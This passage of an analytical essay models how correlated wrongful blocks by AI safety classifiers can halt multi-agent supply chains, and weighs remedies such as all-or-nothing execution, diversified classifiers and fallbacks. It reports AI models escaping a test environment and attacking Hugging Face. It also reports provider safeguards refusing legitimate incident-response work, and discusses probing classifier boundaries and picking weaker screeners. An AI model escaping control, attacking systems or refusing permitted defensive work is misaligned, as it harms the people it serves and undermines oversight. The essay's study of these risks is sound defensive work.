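With the agents split into ten groups with separate networks, the range of payoffs that sustained cooperation first shrank and then partly recovered as exploration increased, whereas with a single network it only shrank. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee set the threshold for sustained cooperation at 15% for the groups and 55% for the single network. The comparison therefore shows only that the groups responded differently to exploration, not that they cooperated more.

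Giving the network more information worked better. Normally its input was only the last moves of an agent and its four neighbours. When Weng and Lee added the current level of randomness and a measure of training progress, cooperation held steady and even rose slightly as exploration increased. Adding just one of the two helped only within a limited range. The level of randomness is the experiment's closest equivalent to a published block rate. Under strong exploration, the network that received only this signal produced less cooperation than the one that received neither.

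## When do shared blocks turn into system-wide failure?

A shared block can stop a whole system even if every agent understands what happened and intends to keep working. Most systems can run for a day without a few of their agents, but not without many at once. The risk of system-wide failure therefore depends on how often more agents are blocked at once than the system can spare, and the average block rate is a poor measure of that.

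### A depot with room for 14 loads

Suppose 50 agents, working for different firms, each send a truck every morning to collect one load of solvent from the same depot. If the classifier blocks an agent's order, its load stays in the yard. The yard has room for 14 leftover loads. With 15, the trucks have no space to turn and nobody can collect anything. At a block rate of 2%, an average of one load stays behind each morning.

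If blocks are independent, the chance that 15 or more of the 50 agents are blocked in one morning is about 4 in 100 trillion, which the depot's owner can ignore. In the mixture model, with a correlation of only 0.1, the shared draw blocks all 50 agents on one morning in 500, or about once in two years of working days.

| 50 agents, *q* = 2% | Independent | Mixture, *ρ* = 0.1 | Beta-binomial, *ρ* = 0.1 |
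|---|---|---|---|
| Average number blocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 15 blocked | 4 in 100 trillion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 30 blocked | practically never | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20,000 |

Doubling the limit, so that the yard fails at 30 leftover loads instead of 15, makes failures about 100 times rarer in the beta-binomial model, where shocks are often partial. The extra space makes no difference in the mixture model. A better classifier that halves the block rate makes failures more than 20,000 times rarer if blocks are independent, but only halves their frequency in the mixture model.

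The owner would have trouble noticing the problem in the records. In the mixture, complete stops account for only a tenth of all blocks, and there is a 61% chance that a year of 250 mornings contains none. Someone who knows the 2% block rate but nothing about how the blocks coincide can conclude only that the chance of failure is somewhere between zero and 1 in 15. (The upper limit applies if the classifier blocks exactly 15 agents on one morning in 15 and nobody on the others.)

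Fitting a model to the records narrows that range, but the narrower range may miss the true value. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that if a fitted model misrepresents how failures depend on each other, its lower limit for a system's reliability can exceed the true reliability, and more data makes this worse. The paper instead considers every pattern of joint failure that fits the measurements and reports the lowest reliability among them, so the guarantee doesn't depend on choosing the right model. On data from a four-stage pipeline, this method guaranteed a reliability of only 24.6% from ten measured statistics and 41.2% from fourteen.

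### How a few blocks stop many agents

So far, this section has considered only blocked agents leaving their load behind. In practice, an agent may also stop because it is waiting for another agent.

Suppose the depot's 50 agents work in ten teams of five, and one agent in each team plans the routes for the other four. If the classifier blocks the planner, the whole team stops, so three blocked planners are now enough to fill the yard. Even if the classifier blocks each agent independently with a probability of 2%, the chance of failure on a given morning rises from 4 in 100 trillion to about 1 in 1,150.

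Waiting also makes stoppages correlated even when blocks are independent. Suppose two agents both need the same planner's output, and all three are blocked independently at the same small rate. About half of each agent's stoppages come from the planner, so the correlation between the two agents' stoppages is about 0.5. An operator who recorded stoppages instead of blocks would wrongly attribute that correlation to the classifier.

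In some real systems, agents depend on other agents' output. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes an investment process run by 44 agents. A "macro" agent first assesses the state of the economy, and a separate agent for each type of asset reads that assessment before estimating returns. Another 21 agents use those estimates to propose portfolios, and one of them can't begin until the other 20 have finished. If a classifier blocked the macro agent and the software waited for it, nearly all the other agents would wait too. The paper doesn't report such a stoppage, so it is evidence that agents depend on each other in this way, but not that a block has spread from one agent to the rest.

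Retries can also turn a block on one topic into an outage for everybody. Suppose a provider's classifier can screen 120 requests a second and normally receives 100, of which 30 concern chemicals. A faulty update makes it block all 30, and the agents' software sends each blocked request three more times. The classifier blocks the retries too, but they raise the load to 70 + 30 × 4 = 190 requests a second. This exceeds the classifier's capacity, so requests unrelated to chemicals also start to time out.

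The outage can then continue after the fault is fixed. Suppose overload cuts the classifier's useful output from 120 to 60 answers a second, because it spends much of its time on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. The provider reverses the update, so only 100 new requests arrive each second and nothing is wrongly blocked. But if senders try each request up to four times until they get an answer, the load settles at about 293 requests a second. The overload continues, and 40 of every 100 new requests fail on all four attempts. If the senders stopped retrying, the load would fall to 100 requests a second, which the classifier could handle once its output recovered to 120.

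In 2021, Nathan Bronson and colleagues described metastable failures, in which a trigger overloads a system and a feedback loop, often retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Shared blocks make a good trigger because they hit many agents at once. If the agents' software waits the same fixed time before trying again, the retries also arrive together.

A fallback model can fail for a similar reason. Suppose 1,000 agents share one that has room for 60 extra requests at a time. At a block rate of 2%, it receives an average of 20 requests per round, and if blocks are independent, the number almost never gets near 60. In the mixture with *ρ* = 0.1, all 1,000 requests arrive together in one round out of 500, and 940 of them get no answer. Although the fallback works in the other 499 rounds, it fails about 9% of all the requests that need it. Customers who normally use the weaker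 fallback model may suffer as well, even if none of their own requests went through the faulty classifier.

When a block ends, the delayed work adds to the normal load. Suppose the classifier blocks all 50 of the depot's agents for three days, and suppliers hold 150 loads until the depot can take them. The depot can handle 60 loads a day and 50 new ones arrive daily, so it can clear only ten of the held loads a day, and delays continue for another 15 days. Some of the returning agents may also repeat orders that an employee has already placed by phone, which would add to the backlog.

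The evidence for these steps is uneven. According to Anthropic's documentation, a resent request gets the same refusal, and a refusal stands if the fallback model is overloaded. Overload caused by retries is well known in ordinary computing. No public incident report seems to show a wrongful block causing such an overload among AI agents, or a backlog of agents causing trouble after a classifier was fixed. Those two steps are inferences from how similar software behaves, and limiting each customer's request rate may prevent them.

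### Blocks that come when help is most urgent

A low average block rate is also misleading if the blocks fall on the few days when the work matters most. According to a first-hand account, this happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker using leading language models, through their providers' commercial interfaces. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as the company put it, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

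The company's later technical report identified the blocked models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). By then OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping a test environment.

The rules that stopped the defenders did not apply to the attacking agents, but Hugging Face explicitly declined to treat this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Neither account gives the number of blocked requests or the time lost before the switch, so we can't tell whether the blocks made the damage worse. Hugging Face also had the staff and computers to run a large model itself, which a small firm under attack might lack.

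The cost of such blocks is easy to underestimate. If *B* is 1 when the classifier blocks a request and 0 otherwise, and *V* is the value of the work, the expected loss is

E[*BV*] = E[*B*]E[*V*] + Cov(*B*, *V*).

Multiplying the average block rate by the average value of an answer leaves out the covariance between them. Suppose a security agent makes one request a day. On 999 days out of 1,000, the answer is worth 1 and the classifier blocks the request 0.1% of the time. On the remaining day there is an attack, the answer is worth 1,000, and the chance of a block is 60%. The average block rate is 0.16%, but the blocks destroy 30% of the total value of the agent's work, and almost all of that loss comes from the covariance.

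When an attack hits many firms, their agents can all be blocked at once, just when the firms need them. All the victims would be sending the same malicious code to the same few providers, so the classifier would be processing nearly identical texts. The same could happen to purchasing agents after a large chemical spill, or to hospitals' agents at the start of an epidemic, since Fable 5's safeguards still redirect questions about virology. None of those cases has been documented. Hugging Face is the only victim of the July attack known to have had its requests blocked, so its case is better evidence that blocks coincide with need than that they are correlated between firms.

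### Why everyone may choose the same classifier

Firms often have no reason to spread themselves over several classifiers, even if sharing one is this risky. Suppose classifier A wrongly blocks 1% of orders and classifier B wrongly blocks 1.5%. For simplicity, assume that in a given round each classifier blocks either all its users or none of them. If firms consider only their own orders, they will all choose A.

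If all 50 firms use A, they are all blocked at once in 1% of rounds. If half of them move to B and the two classifiers fail independently, that happens in only 0.015% of rounds, or about 1/67 as often. The average firm's block rate rises slightly, from 1% to 1.25%.

In a simple example, two hauliers supply one hospital, and either can cover for the other. A block costs a haulier 1, and a day without any delivery costs the hospital 20. If both hauliers use classifier A, the total expected cost is 0.22 a day. If one switches to classifier B, the total falls to about 0.028. The hospital gets the benefit, but the haulier that switches pays an extra 0.005 a day. Both hauliers therefore stay with A unless the hospital covers that extra cost or requires them to use different classifiers in the contract.

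But splitting the firms between classifiers doesn't always help. The solvent depot fails if 15 of its 50 agents stop, so losing either half is enough. With an even split, it fails whenever A or B does, in about 2.5% of rounds instead of 1%. To survive the failure of one classifier, the depot would need fewer than 15 agents on each. With five independent classifiers and ten agents on each, two would have to fail together, which happens in 0.22% of rounds even if all five are as bad as B.

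Assuming independence is also optimistic. If the correlation between A's and B's failures is 0.3, both fail in 0.38% of rounds, and the split reduces the frequency of a total stop by a factor of less than three, instead of 67. Li and colleagues give reason to expect some correlation. When they fine-tuned several language models on the same collection of financial news, errors were correlated across more pairs of models than in their tests with image classifiers. They also trained eight models on housing data, removing a different input from each, and the errors still had moderate to strong correlations.

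Buying models from different companies may not help if the models already differ. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports an experiment with 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent made their failures significantly less correlated, but choosing that model from a different vendor did not reduce the correlation significantly further. The experiment measured failures of the agents themselves, not of a classifier that screened them.

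Banking regulators are familiar with the conflict between individual and common safety, which economists sometimes call the regulator's dilemma. In models of this dilemma, each bank spreads its money over several assets and fails if its losses exceed a limit. This makes any one bank safer, but if all the banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same portfolio and fail together. The dilemma arises only if joint failures are disproportionately expensive. The same condition applies to classifiers. If the cost of *k* blocked firms grows as *k*ˢ, then at *s* = 1 the cost is proportional to the number of blocked firms, and it is better for everyone to use A. In the example with independent classifiers, the even split becomes better once *s* is above about 1.33.

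Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, reached a similar conclusion with only two banks. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, restate his model. Each bank starts with its own asset, and the two assets' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to *s* (here a maximum value, not the exponent above). The banks can exchange part of their assets, and a bank fails if its resulting portfolio is worth less than *d*. The formulas give the following results when *d* is a tenth of *s*.

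| Share of each portfolio in the other bank's asset | A given bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| A quarter | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Half | 2% | 2% |

Full diversification, a half-and-half split of assets, makes each bank five times as safe but doubles the chance that both fail. Exchanging only a quarter of the assets gives each bank most of that benefit and adds a third as much to the chance of joint failure. If a single failure costs 1, the half-and-half split is the cheapest of the three options when a joint failure adds less than 2 to the cost. Exchanging a quarter is cheapest between 2 and 44, and exchanging nothing is cheapest above 44. Wagner therefore finds that the best amount of diversification can be arbitrarily low when a joint crisis brings extra costs.

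A better shared classifier resembles the half-and-half portfolio because it lowers every user's risk and makes all those risks the same. The comparison is limited because banks can mix assets in any proportion, while an operator usually sends each order through one classifier. A bank's failure in the model also depends on the sum of two values, which has no equivalent in blocking.

Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but dispute what follows from it. Banks and regulators commonly use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small, chosen probability. For two banks that diversify equally, Cadenas and colleagues add the portfolios together and find the same chance of an overall loss as without diversification (2% in the example), so by that measure the extra systemic risk disappears. But adding the portfolios lets a surplus at one bank make up for a shortfall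 at the other. Judging blocks this way would make sense if an order that passed at one firm could replace an order blocked at another. It makes little sense for the hospital, which needs at least one truck to come.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can do harm without any sudden failure. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates with an algorithm or with its own human evaluator. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking with the same mistakes, whereas the evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

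Under certain conditions on the mistakes, each of the two firms does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own evaluators. This is because when both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the next person on the same list, so any mistake in the list affects both hires. Using its own evaluator would add a separate judgment. If the algorithm were perfect, sharing it would be best for everyone, so the problem arises when the algorithm is better than the evaluators but not by too much.

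That result concerns who gets chosen, and a moderation classifier doesn't rank anything. It supports the narrower point that choices that are sensible for each party can make the overall outcome worse, even when the shared tool is more accurate. Leaving a shared classifier can also be a mistake. In the solvent swap, both firms benefit if their blocks coincide, so a paint maker that switches to a slightly better classifier of its own may leave its partner delivering alone more often.

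### When one good classifier is worth the risk

A defender of the shared classifier can reply that the comparison between A and B holds their quality fixed. If every firm uses A, its provider sees more mistakes, has more money to correct them, and needs to correct each one only once. Splitting the same effort between two classifiers might make both worse.

If the two classifiers fail independently, A's rate of complete stops would have to fall from 1% to below 0.015% for A alone to have fewer total failures than the split, which would be hard to achieve through maintenance. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, A's rate would only have to fall below 0.38%. The case for using only the best classifier therefore gets stronger as the available classifiers become more similar.

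The reply is also strong where losses add up, as with firms that sell unrelated goods and can send an order a day late. It holds for the depot if the only alternative is an even split, since losing half its agents would stop the depot anyway. Quick repairs also help, because a hospital with two days of supplies can tolerate a complete stop that the provider fixes in an hour, even if such stops are fairly frequent.

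This argument is much weaker where a few hours without any working agent cause irreversible damage. Better maintenance also fixes only the blocks that the provider considers errors. The safeguards that stopped Hugging Face's responders reacted to real attack code, which the provider of a well-maintained classifier may still choose to block.

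## What reduces the harm, and at what cost to screening?

Each remedy for wrongful blocks changes at least one of four things: the block rate *q*, the correlation *ρ*, what happens after a block, or what the agents know about it. Blocks should coincide within a transaction, so that no exchange stops halfway, but be as independent as possible across transactions, so that the whole system doesn't stop at once.

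The table shows how several remedies affect one solvent swap, starting from independent blocks at a 10% rate and agents that always try to deliver. All the figures are calculated.

| Measure | Both deliver | Only one delivers | Neither delivers | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 18% | 1% | 3.105 |
| A notice stops the partner's truck after half of the one-sided blocks | 81% | 9% | 10% | 3.173 |
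| A block on either order cancels both | 81% | 0% | 19% | 3.24 |
| Half as many false positives | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 3.539 |
| One verdict covers the whole swap | 90% | 0% | 10% | 3.6 |
| A fallback model completes nine in ten blocked orders | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% | 3.906 |

The fallback has the best result partly because its row is based on the assumption that the weaker model writes orders as well as the stronger one. Staggered updates, separate classifiers and human review are not in the table because their benefits appear only across many swaps or in emergencies.

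### Fewer false positives

Reducing false positives helps nearly everywhere. A provider can do this by raising the blocking threshold, but that also lets more harmful requests through. Retraining can avoid this if the classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anthropic tried to do with its biology update in August. Anthropic still kept a safety margin, so retraining alone won't bring *q* to zero.

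A third method is to check who the customer is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. The main drawback for screening is that a dishonest applicant who passes the check gets the same access.

If a similar programme covered chemicals, much of its benefit would go to firms outside it. Suppose verification cuts the paint maker's block rate from 10% to 1%, while the cleaning firm's stays at 10% and blocks are independent. The paint maker's average payoff rises by 0.22 per swap and the cleaning firm's by 0.54. The paint maker also delivers alone slightly more often, in 9.9% of swaps instead of 9%. A firm that considers only its own gain may not bother to apply, so it makes sense to verify trading partners together.

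### All or nothing

Databases have long used a procedure called two-phase commit to stop a joint transaction from finishing only in part. For the solvent swap it could work like this:

1. Each agent writes its release order, and the classifier screens it.
2. Each warehouse loads the drums, keeps the truck in the yard and reports to the marketplace that it is ready.
3. If both warehouses are ready by four o'clock, the marketplace releases both trucks. Otherwise it cancels both orders.

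The final release should be a fixed code, not a message that a language model writes. Otherwise, the classifier could block one truck's release after the other truck has left. A fixed code has no content to screen, so exempting it does not reduce safety.

This procedure also changes what the agents choose. Neither firm can end up delivering alone, so the limits on the one-sided block risk no longer apply. In the version of the swap where free drums are worth more than an honest exchange, the procedure removes the incentive to cheat, because a firm that keeps its drums receives none. But a half-completed swap in that version is worth 4 to the two firms together. Because the procedure cancels such swaps, honest firms lose an average of 0.36 each per swap at a block rate of 10%.

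In the original game, cancelling half-swaps always helps, but it leaves trucks and drums idle while they wait. The marketplace also becomes a new common point of failure, because no swap can go ahead while it is down. The procedure works only for things that can wait, such as drums on a truck, because an agent can't take back information that its partner has already read.

With separate verdicts, a single wrongful block cancels the deal, which is why 19% of swaps fail. A classifier that screens both orders together and gives one verdict would cut the failure rate to 10%, assuming the longer text is no more likely to trigger it. However, a harmful deal would then have to pass only once. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful orders and its errors on the two orders are independent, two verdicts miss 1% of harmful deals and a single verdict misses 10%. Screening both orders together might improve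 the classifier's accuracy, but both firms would have to let one provider see the whole deal.

### Shields for joint actions

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error, has working filters for joint actions, called shields. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compares two designs. A centralised shield checks the combined action of all the agents against a formal rule, such as "never two robots in one square", and replaces any unsafe combination with a safe one. Factored shields divide up the map, and each monitors only the robots in its own area. A robot can cross from one area to another only if both shields approve, and otherwise stays where it is, so a crossing is an example of all-or-nothing execution with two screeners.

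Centralised and factored shields both prevented every collision in the tests. Over 20,000 rounds of training with four agents, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in another, while agents with factored shields never collided. But on the grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not construct a centralised shield for more than two agents, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Factored shields handled more agents, though waiting to change shields sometimes slowed the agents down. These results favour joint screening of each swap over joint screening of the whole market.

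When the centralised shield corrects an unsafe combination, it changes as few agents' actions as possible, a principle that would backfire in the swap. It is sensible for robots, because stopping one prevents the crash. But if a solvent order looks dangerous, stopping only that order lets the other truck leave, which produces the half-finished exchange the firms fear. The shield's rule would have to treat a half-finished swap as unsafe too.

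Firms with different providers may have no joint screen. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a similar problem with a line of self-driving cars, each with its own shield. A car's shield can keep it away from the car ahead but can't stop the car behind from hitting it, so no shield can guarantee the safety of a car in the middle without assuming something about the others. They settle the coordination in advance, so the cars don't need to communicate on the road. Each shield may assume that the car behind won't hit its own car, because the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

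Providers could give a comparable guarantee by promising never to block a release after its order has passed the first check. Each firm could then send its truck as soon as both orders had passed, but the providers would be unable to stop an order that they later recognised as harmful. The mathematical guarantees of these shields don't carry over to a moderation classifier, because the shields work from an exact definition of an unsafe state, while the classifier estimates harm from text.

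### Common within a deal, independent across deals

Suppose 50 pairs of firms swap solvents every day, the block rate is 2%, and one haulier serves them all. The haulier can rebook the trucks for up to ten failed swaps a day. The table compares five ways the blocks could be distributed.

| How blocks fall | Half-finished swaps per day | Failed swaps per day, including half-finished ones | Chance that more than ten swaps fail in a day |
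|---|---|---|---|
| Independently for every agent | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Together within a swap, independently across swaps | 0 | 1 | 1 in 270 million |
| On all 100 agents or none | 0 | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| On all the paint makers or none, and separately on all the cleaning firms or none | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1 in 25 |
| On both sides of ten swaps at a time, through five independent classifiers | 0 | 1 | 1 in 260 |

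The average payoff per firm is 3.92 if blocks always coincide within a swap and 3.81 if they are independent within it, however blocks are correlated across swaps. The effects of correlation across swaps therefore don't show up in a firm's own accounts, but the haulier sees them.

The fourth row, where the paint makers all choose one provider and the cleaning firms another, is the worst arrangement in the table. Whenever exactly one classifier fails, all 50 swaps stop halfway. Anybody trying to diversify could mistake it for a prudent choice, because no classifier covers more than half of the agents.

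Traffic should therefore be split among classifiers by swap, so that both sides of each swap use the same classifier. This is easy if firms trade in fixed pairs. If they have many partners, a marketplace could assign a classifier to each swap and send both agents' messages through it. Firms are unlikely to arrange this themselves, since each gains by choosing the classifier with the lowest block rate.

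Using several classifiers can also let wrongdoers choose which one screens their requests. Suppose four of the five miss 1% of harmful requests and the fifth misses 5%. Someone who can choose will use the fifth, so the system will miss 5% of that person's harmful requests. Random assignment lowers the average miss rate to 1.8%, but only if users can't cancel a deal and reopen it until they get the weak classifier. The marketplace could prevent that by fixing the assignment for each pair of firms.

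### How different are separately built systems?

The five-classifier row assumes that the classifiers fail independently, but experience with other software suggests otherwise. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs for the same task, and the computer takes the majority result. This assumes the programs will rarely be wrong about the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with 27 student programmers at two universities in Virginia and California.

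Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

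Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. One California program failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia program failed on. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved at least two programs. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

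Besides hard inputs, Knight and Leveson offered another explanation: testing may catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If this also happens with classifiers, providers' tuning before a release could leave their classifiers' remaining errors more alike.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Shape of Code reports that agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 of the programs passed the acceptance test. In each language, two or more programs failed together on about 425 of the million inputs, compared with the 6 to 57 expected if the programs failed independently.

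A second program was still a good backup in most cases, even though there were ten times as many joint failures as expected. Knight and Leveson's published failure counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random also failed only about 2% of the time. One poor program accounted for half of all the failures, and without it the figure would be at most 4%. But the Virginia program with 323 failures would have gained nothing from its California counterpart. An operator should therefore measure the joint errors of the two classifiers it plans to use, on its own kind of orders, instead of relying on an average or on the vendors' names.

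The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that diversity never works. In the fleet of 50 swaps, if the five classifiers' failures have a correlation of 0.3, as in the mixture model, more than ten swaps fail on about 1 day in 115 instead of 1 in 260. That is still less than half as often as with one classifier for everybody.

### Two classifiers on one message

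When an agent writes to a partner at another provider, one classifier screens the message on its way out and another on its way in. Suppose each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and misses 10% of harmful ones.

| Screening | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| The same classifier twice, on the same text | 1% | 10% |
| Two classifiers, errors correlated at 0.3 | 1.69% | 3.7% |
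| Two classifiers, independent errors | 1.99% | 1% |

A second pass through one shared classifier catches no more harmful messages and adds no false positives. Two independent classifiers catch far more harmful messages but nearly double the wrongful blocks. Correlation between their errors shrinks both effects, though at a correlation of 0.3 most of the safety benefit remains. An operator could instead make a single classifier stricter until it blocks 1.69% of harmless messages, as the pair does at that correlation. A second classifier is worth adding only if the pair catches more harmful messages than the stricter single classifier would.

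The second check could also use different evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that when monitors checked payments against different evidence, a rule that counted sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at the same level of safety.

### Updates in stages

Software companies often release an update to a few customers first, so they can find faults before it reaches everyone. Doing this with a classifier makes blocking less correlated across deals, but a careless rollout also makes it less correlated within each deal.

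Suppose a faulty update blocks every solvent order, and the provider first gives it to a random 10% of firms. In 18% of swaps, one firm has the new version and the other has the old one, so only one truck leaves. In another 1%, neither leaves. If the provider instead updates both sides of each swap at the same time, 10% of swaps don't start and none stops halfway. A provider may not know which firms trade with each other, but it could update a whole industry in one region together, or let a marketplace decide the order in which firms are updated.

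The drawback of a slow rollout depends on the purpose of the update. If the update only reduces false positives, some firms get unnecessary blocks for longer. If it closes a known gap, every customer on the old version still has the gap, and a wrongdoer can look for one of them. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier after the discovery by Amazon's researchers, a slow rollout would have left the technique they found working for part of the traffic. For urgent fixes, the provider could first run the new version on live traffic for an hour or two without letting it block anything, and compare its verdicts with the old version's.

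### Telling the other party

Bricken and colleagues explain that the refusal code for a block on Fable 5 can include a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. Only the blocked agent's software receives the code. A provider could also send the partner a short, signed, machine-readable notice with the deal's number and the fact that a classifier stopped the order.

If the notice arrives before the partner's truck leaves, it has the same effect as all-or-nothing execution. If it arrives later, it can't save the drums, but it can prevent retaliation. The notice also gives firms that follow the excuse rule better evidence than their partner's word.

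Notices also help people who want to get harmful requests past the classifier, since each one reveals a little about where the boundary lies. Anthropic described this trade-off in June 2026, when it dropped its plan for invisible limits on some requests. The company estimated that these limits would have affected roughly 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it argued that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. At the end of the statement, which frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company added that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives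 until the classifiers improved.

Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but the exchange game gives a break-even point. If blocks are independent at 10% and notices always arrive in time to stop the other truck, each firm is better off as long as the notices don't push the block rate above about 11.9%. At low block rates, the limit is a similar proportional increase of a little under a fifth. Agents that deal repeatedly can accept a larger increase because notices also prevent mistaken punishments.

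Anthropic's trade-off concerns what the blocked user learns. A notice to the partner that omits the category would add little, since the blocked side already has its refusal code and the partner will soon notice that the drums haven't arrived. But the notice would reveal that the customer's order set off a safety check, and a firm whose orders keep doing so may lose partners who don't know how often such checks are wrong.

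### Fallbacks and people

Of all the measures, a fallback model can save the largest number of harmless orders while keeping the classifier just as strict. Harmful requests that the classifier catches go to a weaker model, which can do less with them. This protection depends on the weaker model's limits, so a provider has to reassess the protection whenever it upgrades that model.

The fallback may be missing when an agent needs it. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers can't turn it on for a whole account. Every request has to include the setting, and retry buttons and sub-agents often build their own requests without it. At launch, the automatic version didn't work through several other companies' cloud services, so developers using those services had to add the fallback to their own software. Two firms can therefore believe they have the same fallback when only one does. A block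 can also arrive while the model is still writing, which leaves an incomplete order. The agent's software should discard the fragment and have the fallback model write the whole order again.

Human review is too slow and expensive to use on every block, but it can help most where a block does the most damage. In the earlier security agent example, blocks on the rare days with an attack destroyed 30% of the value of the agent's work. If reviewers could release four out of five of those blocked requests in time, the loss would fall to about 6%.

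The existing routes don't seem built for such emergencies. In its statement, Anthropic listed a feedback command, a thumbs-down button and an appeal form for mistaken flags, and said the reports help tune the classifiers. An urgent route would attract people who falsely claim an emergency, and reviewers in a hurry would let some of them through. Checking security teams and hospitals in advance would be safer, because reviewers would then need to judge only the request.

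Correlated blocks can overwhelm reviewers too. If 100 urgent orders arrive at once and each takes six minutes to review, two reviewers need five hours to clear them. If all 100 were blocked because of the same data sheet, one person could read the sheet once and release every order in six minutes. But if that one decision were wrong, it would release a harmful request 100 times.
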